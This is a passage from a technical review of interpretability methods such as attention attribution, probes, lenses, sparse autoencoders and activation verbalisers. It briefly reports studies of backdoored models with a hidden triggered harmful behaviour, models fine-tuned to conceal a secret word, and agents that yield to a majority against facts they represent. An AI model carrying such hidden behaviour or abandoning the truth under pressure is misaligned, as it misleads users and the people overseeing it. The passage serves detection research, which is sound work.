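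The test covered seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four classification tasks, for a total of 28 combinations. The median win rate was 62%. The win rate was above 55%, the paper's threshold for positive evidence, in 19 combinations and below 50% in four. Attention therefore usually beat random words, though often not by much. It was more reliable than gradients, which did worse than random in 14 combinations. Serrano and Smith found the reverse for small classifiers, although the two tests measure different things.

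The result also depended on how the researchers removed the other words. Deleting them leaves an unnatural fragment, so Basu and Chakraborty also tried replacing them with words from other examples. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate fell from 86% with deletion to 43% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, it was 77% with both methods. Changing the removal method moved five of the 28 combinations across the 55% line. GPT-2's win rate on short film reviews also varied from 43% to 73% across five wordings of the same instruction. Win rates had no detectable correlation with how well the highlighted words matched the ones people had marked as important, so maps that looked sensible were not detectably more accurate.

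### Removing parts of the prompt

Asking the model to cite its sources takes less work, but the citation is itself generated text. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to cite the seconds of an audio clip that supported each sentence of its answer. Of the 120 answers that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions. Hiding the cited parts of the clip lowered the answer's probability by about a third as much as hiding the same number of parts chosen by attention. Another model's citations did better than attention on documents and video, so citations from some models are more trustworthy than those from others.

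Context attribution by removal measures dependence directly. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and other researchers introduced in 2024, works as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove each source with a probability of one half, and record the probability that the model now gives to its original answer.
3. Repeat this with different random removals, typically 32 to 256 times.
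4. Convert the probabilities to log-odds and fit a linear model that predicts them from which sources were present. Each source's coefficient is its score.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets small coefficients to zero. This suits the problem because most statements rely on only a few sentences, and it allows fewer runs than there are sources.

Suppose a bicycle shop's web page states that a blue bicycle costs 40 euros a day, that the deposit is twice the daily price, and that the shop opens at nine. A model reads the page and answers that the deposit is 80 euros. The log-odds of that answer might be:

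| Sentences present | Log-odds of "80 euros" |
|---|---|
| Price and deposit rule | 3 |
| Price only | −2 |
| Deposit rule only | −2 |
| Neither | −2 |

The average log-odds are 0.5 with the price and −2 without it, so the price scores 2.5. The deposit rule also scores 2.5, and the opening time scores 0. (LASSO would shrink the scores slightly.) Removing one sentence at a time would give the price and the rule a score of 5 each, which wrongly suggests that removing both would lower the log-odds by 10. The ContextCite scores add up to the correct figure of 5, but they understate the effect of removing only one of the two sentences, because a linear model cannot represent an answer that depends on having both.

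Random removal is more useful than leave-one-out testing when the context repeats information. If two sentences each state that the deposit is 80 euros, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a leave-one-out test scores both 0. ContextCite sometimes removes both, so it gives each a score of 2.5. Redundant training documents cause the same problem for influence scores, but an analyst cannot retrain a large model hundreds of times, as they can rerun a prompt.

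The scores predict well how removing parts of the prompt affects the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite on three models and three datasets. They used the linear datamodeling score, but removed random parts of the prompt instead of retraining the model. ContextCite scored between 0.77 and 0.97, and AttriBoT, a faster approximation of leave-one-out, scored between 0.75 and 0.94. Trinh and colleagues point out that the measure favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to the same kind of random removals.

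ContextCite also needs the probability of the original answer after each removal. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that this requires full access to the model's logits, which many commercial services do not provide. Users of those services can still delete a sentence, run the prompt again and compare the two answers.

### Answers the model already knew

Removing a sentence from the prompt can't show whether it was relevant if the model already learned the fact it states in training. If a prompt asks for the capital of Texas and contains the sentence "Austin is the capital of Texas", a competent model will answer "Austin" with or without that sentence, so the sentence gets a score near zero, as would a sentence about the weather.

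Trinh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on cybersecurity documents. They then asked the models questions, attaching three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three based on documents the models had not seen. Scores from ContextCite and two other removal methods shifted downwards after fine-tuning. Agreement between each method's passage rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. When they used the scores to guess which passages the model had already learned from, no method was right more than 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

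They describe these attributions as unfaithful, but whether they are depends on what the analyst wants to know. A score near zero is correct if the analyst is asking whether the answer depended on the sentence being in the prompt. It is misleading only if the analyst concludes that the sentence is irrelevant or does not support the answer. Asking the model the same question without any context is a simple precaution. If the model gives the same answer, low scores are little evidence about which passages support it.

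### Answers that pass through earlier text

A model often writes out reasoning before its answer. Removing a sentence from the prompt while keeping the reasoning may have little effect on the answer, because the reasoning already contains that sentence's information. Walker and Ewetz found that most attribution methods measure only the prompt's direct influence on each generated word and leave out the influence of earlier generated words.

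Their method, CAGE, follows both. Suppose 0.1 of the influence on an answer comes from prompt sentence A and 0.9 from a sentence of the model's reasoning. Of the influence on that reasoning sentence, 0.2 comes from A and 0.8 from prompt sentence B. Counting only direct influence gives A all the credit. Including influence through the reasoning gives A 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 and B 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Walker and Ewetz report average improvements in faithfulness of up to 40%. However, CAGE sets negative influences to zero, so it cannot show that a sentence counted against the answer.

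In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) did something similar for conversations with AI agents. In one conversation, an airline's assistant told a customer that travel insurance would provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution pointed to the previous message, which confirmed the cancellation but did not mention insurance. Tracing each step back in turn led to the customer's health reason for cancelling and to the insurance entry in the booking record. Across the benchmark, repeated tracing found 82% to 94% of the original sources, compared with 11% to 38% for ordinary attribution.

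Those percentages measure where information entered the conversation, which is not necessarily what the answer depended on. Language models wrote the reference answers, and people checked a sample. In the airline and retail conversations, GPT-4.1 wrote the replies, but the attention weights came from smaller open models that read the transcripts afterwards. A different model's attention can help locate the source of a claim, but it isn't evidence of how GPT-4.1 used the conversation.

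### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined attention with removal in a method called AT2 (Attribution with Attention). It gives every head a coefficient for how well its attention predicts the effects of removal:

score of a source = sum over heads of (coefficient × the head's attention to the source)

A head's attention to a source is the total weight it gives to the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Suppose one head gives sentence A 0.6 and sentence B 0.2, while another gives A 0.1 and B 0.7. Averaging the two heads ranks B first, with 0.45 to A's 0.35. If the coefficients estimated from removals are 2 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, the weighted sum is 1.21 for A and 0.47 for B, which ranks A first.

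The researchers learned AT2's coefficients for each model from 2,000 example prompts, with 32 random removals on each. AT2 consistently did better than gradients and than averaging attention over all heads, and about as well as ContextCite with a large number of removals. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did badly. In one example, that model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal by listing distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One of its heads attended strongly to those three numbers in the match report, while the average over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token. Coefficients learned from general prompts worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself.

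Yan and colleagues made a similar comparison on models that also accept images, audio and video. They tested equal weights for all heads in the last third of the layers against learned weights for every head. The table shows how much more the answer's log-probability per token fell when they hid the top-ranked parts of the input than when they hid random parts, so higher values are better.

| Model and input | Equal weights | Learned weights |
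|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, documents | 0.351 | 0.374 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, audio | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, video | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, documents | 0.105 | 0.432 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, audio | 0.136 | 0.169 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, video | 0.024 | 0.067 |

Learning the head weights made little difference for Qwen, the model on which the researchers had chosen their settings. For MiniCPM, it made attention four times as effective on documents, and about four fifths of the learned weight was on heads outside the late layers. An analyst could not have seen from an attention map that equal weights worked for Qwen but not for MiniCPM, and could have found this only by removing parts of the input.

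Learned weights also corrected a bias towards long passages, which can collect more total attention because they have more tokens. With equal weights, document scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with document length. When Yan and colleagues divided by length, the bias reversed, with a correlation of −0.60. With learned weights, the correlation was 0.08. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that a baseline that averages attention over a text's tokens, instead of adding it up, performed poorly.

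AT2 is still limited by its reliance on attention. A model attends to whatever helps it predict the next token, including evidence for words it does not choose. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its attention is likely to cover evidence for both, so AT2's scores for "cat" will partly reflect evidence for "dog". Like ContextCite, AT2 also adds up the sources' separate scores, so it cannot show that an answer needed two sentences together.

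Once AT2's coefficients have been learned, explaining an answer with it takes less than half as long as running the model once over the text, while ContextCite needs at least 32 runs. But learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs, enough to use ContextCite with 32 removals on 2,000 answers. ContextCite therefore takes far less computation to explain a single answer, unless someone has already learned the coefficients for that model.

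Attention weights are usable evidence of which parts of a prompt an answer depended on if someone has calibrated them, on the same model, against the effects of removing parts of the prompt. A reader can check an uncalibrated attention map for a single answer by deleting the most highlighted sentence and comparing the drop in the answer's probability with the drops from separately deleting several random sentences of similar length.

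## Reading information out of activations

Attention weights and removal tests can only identify words in the prompt, and the Dallas prompt does not contain "Texas". If the model represents Texas as a step towards answering "Austin", the evidence has to come from its activations. Researchers read these mainly with linear probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders.

This section compares the tools on an invented model with 30 layers. After layer 15, the model's activation at the last word of the prompt, "is", represents Texas but not yet Austin. All readings of this model below are also invented.

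### Linear probes

A linear probe computes a score for each possible label from an activation h:

scores = W h + b

The probe then converts the scores to probabilities the same way a language model converts logits. To build a probe for US states, an analyst runs the model on prompts about several hundred cities, saves the layer-15 activation from each and labels it with the city's state. A training program adjusts W and b until the probe predicts the labels. On the Dallas prompt, the probe might give Texas a score of 5, Oklahoma 2, California 1 and every other state −3. Texas then has a probability of 92%.

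A probe's accuracy is only informative on examples outside its training set. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of 500 examples perfectly, including a random one. If the prompts are split at random, prompts about Dallas may land in both the training and test sets, and the probe may simply have learned that activations typical of "Dallas" have the label Texas. Holding out whole cities prevents this. Apart from the activation, the probe's only information about geography comes from its training pairs, so if none of them were about Dallas and it still predicts Texas, the connection must come from the activation.

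Testing the probe on data from another source also helps, because prompts written to one template share quirks that a probe can learn. Barez and colleagues describe a demanding test by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They built a detector from question-and-answer pairs such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no, using the difference between the average activations for the two answers as its direction. These pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet a triggered prompt scored higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues think this worked because the two groups of activations are so far apart that many directions separate them. The result is therefore good evidence that the triggered state is easy to recognise,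 but weaker evidence that the detector's direction represents danger.

### Random labels as a control

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an older language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so the probe had to recognise the word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

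| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it learned random tags almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore poor evidence that ELMo's activations represent grammar. Selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random tags, can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises their tags.

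Later researchers criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, which makes the task fairly trivial memorisation and unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random parameters. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so the probe is not always the cause of low selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the probe and the activations together can encode the labels. This measure stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not.

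The random-label control is still a quick way to detect a probe that can learn arbitrary labels. For the state probe, the analyst would assign each city a random state and retrain the probe. If the retrained probe does nearly as well on new prompts about the same cities, the original probe's accuracy mostly shows that it can recognise city names.

### What the prompt already reveals

A person can infer "Texas" from the word "Dallas" alone, and the word's input vector may also contain the association before the model has computed anything. The analyst should therefore train a second probe on that vector. If it does as well as the layer-15 probe, the layer-15 result reflects information already present in the word and gives no evidence of an intermediate step.

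Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can mislead without such a comparison. They trained small sentence-reading networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to predict the tense of new sentences. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probe for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data was right 82.9% of the time.

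Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on the ordinary data, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61%. But networks that learned their word vectors from scratch still encoded properties that their task did not require, including, in an artificial test, one that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

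These networks were older and much smaller than current language models. Storing information that may never be needed makes even more sense for a language model, because it processes the word "Dallas" before the words that determine which fact about the city is relevant. Running the state probe on "The population of Dallas is" as well provides a useful check. If the probe detects Texas just as clearly there, its result on the original prompt is evidence of how the model represents Dallas, but provides very little evidence of how the model reached "Austin".

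### Lenses

A probe can only find what its builder thought to label. The logit lens needs no labels, because it treats a middle layer as if it were the last one:

logit lens = softmax(W_U × norm(h))

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W_U holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits to probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, after finding that the lists for GPT-2 converged fairly steadily on the final answer from layer to layer.

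The tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, proposed as an improvement, first translates the activation with a matrix A and a vector b learned for each layer:

tuned lens = softmax(W_U × norm(A h + b))

The training program chooses A and b so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. On the invented model, the highest-ranked tokens might be:

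| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | unrelated word fragments | "the", "located", "a" |
| 15 | "Texas", "Texan", "Dallas" | "Austin", "Houston", "Texas" |
| 25 | "Austin", "Texas", "Houston" | "Austin", "Houston", "San" |

The logit lens assumes, often wrongly, that a middle layer represents a concept in the same direction as the last layer. Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also favours some tokens regardless of the prompt. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, they found a gap of 4 to 5 bits between the lens's average probabilities and the model's at most layers. For comparison, the gap between the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family was 0.0068 bits. A token that the lens ranks highly may therefore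 rank highly for almost any prompt.

One way to correct for this is to look up a control word in the same list. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines whether AI agents still represent a fact after giving in to a majority that contradicts it. It counts a hit in each layer where an intermediate name ranks among the top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,256. It then averages the hits over a range of layers chosen in advance and subtracts the average for an unrelated name. If "Texas" made the top 100 in 70% of the layers and "Ohio" in 15%, the result would be 55 percentage points.

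Such a control matters more when the search is wider. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses the tuned lens to look for the intermediate name at two positions in every layer, because the layer where the name is clearest varies from prompt to prompt. The wider search makes a real signal harder to miss, but it also makes false hits more likely. In a 30-layer model, it involves 60 checks per prompt. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false hit, 45% of prompts would have at least one. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring layers are similar, but an analyst can only find out how much lower by searching for control names in the same way.

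The tuned lens largely removes the bias and predicts the final output much better. Belrose and colleagues also found that the directions with the most effect on the lens tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model. But the lens is trained to predict the model's final output. If activations that contain "Texas" and "capital" usually lead to "Austin", the matrix A can learn to turn the first two into the third. The tuned lens would then show "Austin" at layer 15 of the invented model, ten layers before the model computes it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens does tend to show the final answer early on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps. They consider even the plain logit lens more useful for finding such steps. An analyst who uses a tuned lens on the Dallas prompt could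 easily and wrongly conclude that the model recalled "Austin" directly.

Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens to avoid this problem. It replaces A with J, the rate at which small changes to the activation change the final layer's activations at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the activation unchanged. Because J measures the effect of small changes, it is less likely to pick up conclusions that usually follow from a concept but that the model has not reached yet. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

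In roughly the first third of the model, this lens's lists are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they show only the next token. Each model also needs its own fitted J. *Silent Dissent* refitted the lens for Gemma because the published one had been fitted to the model before its chat training. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online demonstration, lets outsiders try the lens on an open Qwen model with a question much like the Dallas one, "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?"

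### Sparse autoencoders

A lens can only name single tokens. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features from a large collection of activations. For an activation h, it computes how active each feature is and then tries to rebuild h from the active ones:

z = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)

rebuilt h = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises the squared difference between h and the rebuilt version, plus a penalty on the total activity in z. The penalty keeps most features at zero. Newer versions limit the number of active features in other ways. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. A typical autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, has 73,728 features and uses a few hundred or fewer at a time.

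In the invented model, the three most active features at "is" might be labeled "Texas", with a strength of 6, "capital cities", with 4, and "completing a factual statement", with 2. If their directions are at right angles to each other and each has length 1, together they account for 36 + 16 + 4 = 56 units of the activation's squared length. If the total squared length is 80, that is 70%. The remaining 30% comes from weaker features and the part of the activation that the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

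The training produces directions without names, so they need labels. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to write them. The model reads up to 15 passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description of the feature. A second copy then gets the description and 100 new passages, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't, and predicts which ones activate it, with its accuracy serving as the label's score.

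This test catches wrong labels but can miss ones that are too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on text about Texas, and its label is "places in the United States". The second model would correctly accept all 50 active passages. If only three of the random passages mentioned an American place, the model would wrongly accept those and still score 97%. Before relying on a "Texas" label, an analyst should check the feature on passages about Oklahoma and California.

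The labelled features may also cover only a small part of the activation. One of the better autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained left 15% of the variance in Gemma's activations unexplained. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an autoencoder on GPT-2 small's activations for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The autoencoder explained an unusually high 99.7% of the variance, probably because the sentences were so similar. But the 15 features that responded to particular names, which an analyst would quote in an explanation, accounted for only 31%.

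A feature can also be inactive when its concept is present. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that was not active on "short", because a separate feature for "short" had absorbed part of the first feature's direction. This lets the autoencoder use one feature instead of two. A "Dallas" feature could similarly absorb the Texas direction, leaving the "Texas" feature inactive on the prompt under study. A linear probe for Texas would still find the information, so comparing the probe with the feature can expose the problem.

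The list of features also depends on the training run. Barez and colleagues, citing work by Paulo and Belrose, report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers train the same kind of autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed. Rare features are less likely to reappear than common, clear ones, so a claim that rests on one rare feature needs support from a second autoencoder.

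### How well random features do

Korznikov and colleagues examined whether the usual tests can distinguish learned features from random ones. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the true directions; one found only 3. The fourth type found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, the fourth type found 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the directions that make them up.

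They then trained autoencoders on real activations with some parts fixed or restricted. One version kept the feature directions fixed at random values, and another let them move only slightly from random starting points. A third fixed the encoder, which determines what makes each feature active, and learned only the thresholds and the directions. On several tests, these did nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders. With slightly movable directions, labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 after full training. With fixed directions, the best single feature for a concept such as sentiment or programming language predicted it with 70% accuracy, the same as after full training.

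The best defence of sparse autoencoders is that these baselines are less random than they sound. The second version had to keep each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 to its starting point. That still allows a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so this version could still learn a lot. Both versions that restricted the directions also learned when each feature should be active, and label scores measure only that. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. The two versions with fully fixed parts also reconstructed activations much less well, explaining 58% and 60% of the variance instead of 85%.

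Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". This is a convincing defence of the method, but it does not make the label scores more reliable. If nearly a third of features with random encoders get label scores above 0.7, a score of 0.75 for one "Texas" feature is weak evidence. With 73,728 features to search, an analyst is also likely to find one that matches a concept by chance. A published reading is much stronger if the analysts chose the feature on one set of prompts, tested it on another, and ran the same search on a random baseline.

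### Successful and failed readings

A sound reading shows that the activation contains the information and that this particular method can recover it, but not that the model used it.

A failed reading establishes even less, because the information may be there in a form that the method cannot recover. Suppose a model records whether a city is a state capital in two numbers, which are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for capitals and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for other cities. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe fails, although a small network could tell them apart perfectly. Lenses have trouble with names longer than one token. On a prompt about Albuquerque, the intermediate state is New Mexico, but if a lens shows "New", that could equally be the start of New York or New Jersey.

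Gurnee and colleagues found a case where the model clearly used information that their lens did not show. They gave Claude a passage set in the past and asked it to predict the next word. The word "past" never appeared among the lens's top tokens, yet the prediction was in the right tense. When they asked Claude for the time of the events instead, "past" did appear while the model processed the same passage. Someone who had seen only the first set of readings might have concluded that the model had not represented the tense.

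## Describing activations in plain language

A lens returns single tokens, and a sparse autoencoder returns features that still need labels. A verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations, writes sentences. Given the activation at "is" in the Dallas prompt, it might write "a question about the capital of Texas". This is easier to read than a list of features, but a verbaliser can make up details. It has also learned that Dallas is in Texas, so it might mention Texas even if the activation doesn't encode it.

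### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. To use one, an analyst:

1. runs the model under study on a prompt and saves its activations at one layer;
2. writes a question for the oracle, with a placeholder token for each saved activation;
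3. adds the saved activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders, in one of its first layers;
4. lets the oracle generate an answer.

The addition follows this formula:

new activation = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, v is the saved activation, and the bars stand for length. Only the direction of v affects the result. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the oracle continues with (3, 9).

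The training data consisted of about a million questions with known answers. Some were about instructions given to the model under study, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In about 600,000, the task was to give the words just before or after the saved activations.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. The prompts did not contain the word, so the oracle could not have copied it from them. However, Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and usually answer even when their confidence is low.

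### Natural language autoencoders

The question put to an oracle can suggest an answer. Asking which state an activation represents, for instance, implies that it represents one. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an NLA as a pair of models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token's vector in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those passages alone.

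The researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise text snippets by listing what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this initial training, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those from which the reconstructor can closely recover the original. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the summaries.

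The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If the average squared error is 0.2 and the average squared distance from the mean is 0.8, the FVE is 0.75. Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training for the three Claude models in the paper. It is an average over many activations, so it does not measure how good any one description is.

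### Why a false sentence can score well

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and ran an NLA on the activation at the end of the line. The description mentioned a rabbit several times, and the model ended its second line with "rabbit". But the description also quoted "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt.

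An invented quotation can still help the reconstructor. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8), where the first number represents playful verse and the second represents a rabbit, and the description includes an invented line of verse. From the full description, the reconstructor produces (0.64, 0.77), a squared error of 0.0025. Without the quotation, the description is less like a poem and the reconstructor produces (0.28, 0.96), a squared error of 0.128, so training would favour the description with the quotation.

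Reconstruction can't detect systematic errors either. Suppose the verbaliser swapped "Texas" and "California" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The FVE would stay the same, but the description of the Dallas prompt would name the wrong state. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses a similar argument to prove that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions. The paper also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an NLA from implausible descriptions. That NLA reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a normal one, although only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible.

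A true description of an activation may not explain anything. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. For example, "the last word of a question about Dallas" might identify the activation at "is" very well without explaining how the model gets to "Austin".

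### How many of the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs made false claims about the input "at a substantial rate", and that this rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak test of any single claim.

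Independent researchers Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) got worse results in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They had a language model split each description into separate claims and check them against the input. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the input contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. Yet the descriptions were informative enough that a judge shown only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

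Lek and colleagues also used Anthropic's method to train NLAs for three open models. Unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose, and an index combining these claims with writing faults correlated with the FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. A different training reward reduced the share of claims that were unsupported from 78–84% to 61–73%.

These percentages may overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the input neither stated nor implied it, so a correct description of what the model was about to write could count against the NLA. That is a less plausible explanation for the invented names in one description. According to the input, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was giving somebody's real name, but the names it contained were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell"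 and "Tracy Ellzell".

### The prompt, the model or the verbaliser

If an oracle outputs "Texas" on the Dallas prompt, the model under study may have represented Texas, or the oracle may have recovered the word "Dallas" from the activation and supplied the state from its own training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier verbalisers on the usual test questions, such as which currency a country uses. They compared them with an ordinary copy of the model that was given the prompt and the question but no activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the better verbaliser and the ordinary copy each answered 64% of the questions correctly. On Ministral 8B, the verbaliser scored 61% and the ordinary copy 68%. Scores on these questions therefore could not show that a verbaliser was reading anything beyond the prompt.

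The team then fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, which the verbalisers had never seen. When each person's country fitted their name, the better verbaliser named the country 72% of the time. It was right 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts so that names gave no clue, and never when both the people and their attributes were fantasy. In a reverse test, the verbaliser had learned about the fantasy people and the model under study had not. The verbaliser's answers matched the invented facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these matches could be lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers, but none could have come from the model under study.

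Activation oracles have more varied training and do somewhat better. On a similar set of shuffled facts, Karvonen and colleagues report about 14% accuracy for open models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. They report 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These results and the secret-word results are reasonable evidence that oracles can read some information that is not in the prompt.

Activation oracles do not reliably describe what a model's activations contain. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, wrote pairs of maths problems in which one version lacked a necessary number. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that fitted the model's reasoning on both versions. They gave the oracle only the activations from these phrases, recorded after the model had read each version. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same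 verdict for both versions on whether information was missing, and it never identified what was missing. In another test, 49% of its answers were too vague or generic to be of much use.

Denamganaï ran a similar test on NLAs. A judge read a description of an activation and ranked a true account of the conversation against fluent accounts with one or two false details. On a scale where 0% is the result with descriptions from the wrong conversations and 100% is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. When the judge read the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better for recognising which conversation an activation came from, which fits the finding that their themes are more accurate than their details.

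The same paper includes a test more relevant to tracing an answer. Some prompts contained a hint, and rerunning them without it confirmed that the hint had changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### Confidence and silence

It is useless to ask the oracle how sure it is. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance.

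| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Correct answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 40–53% |
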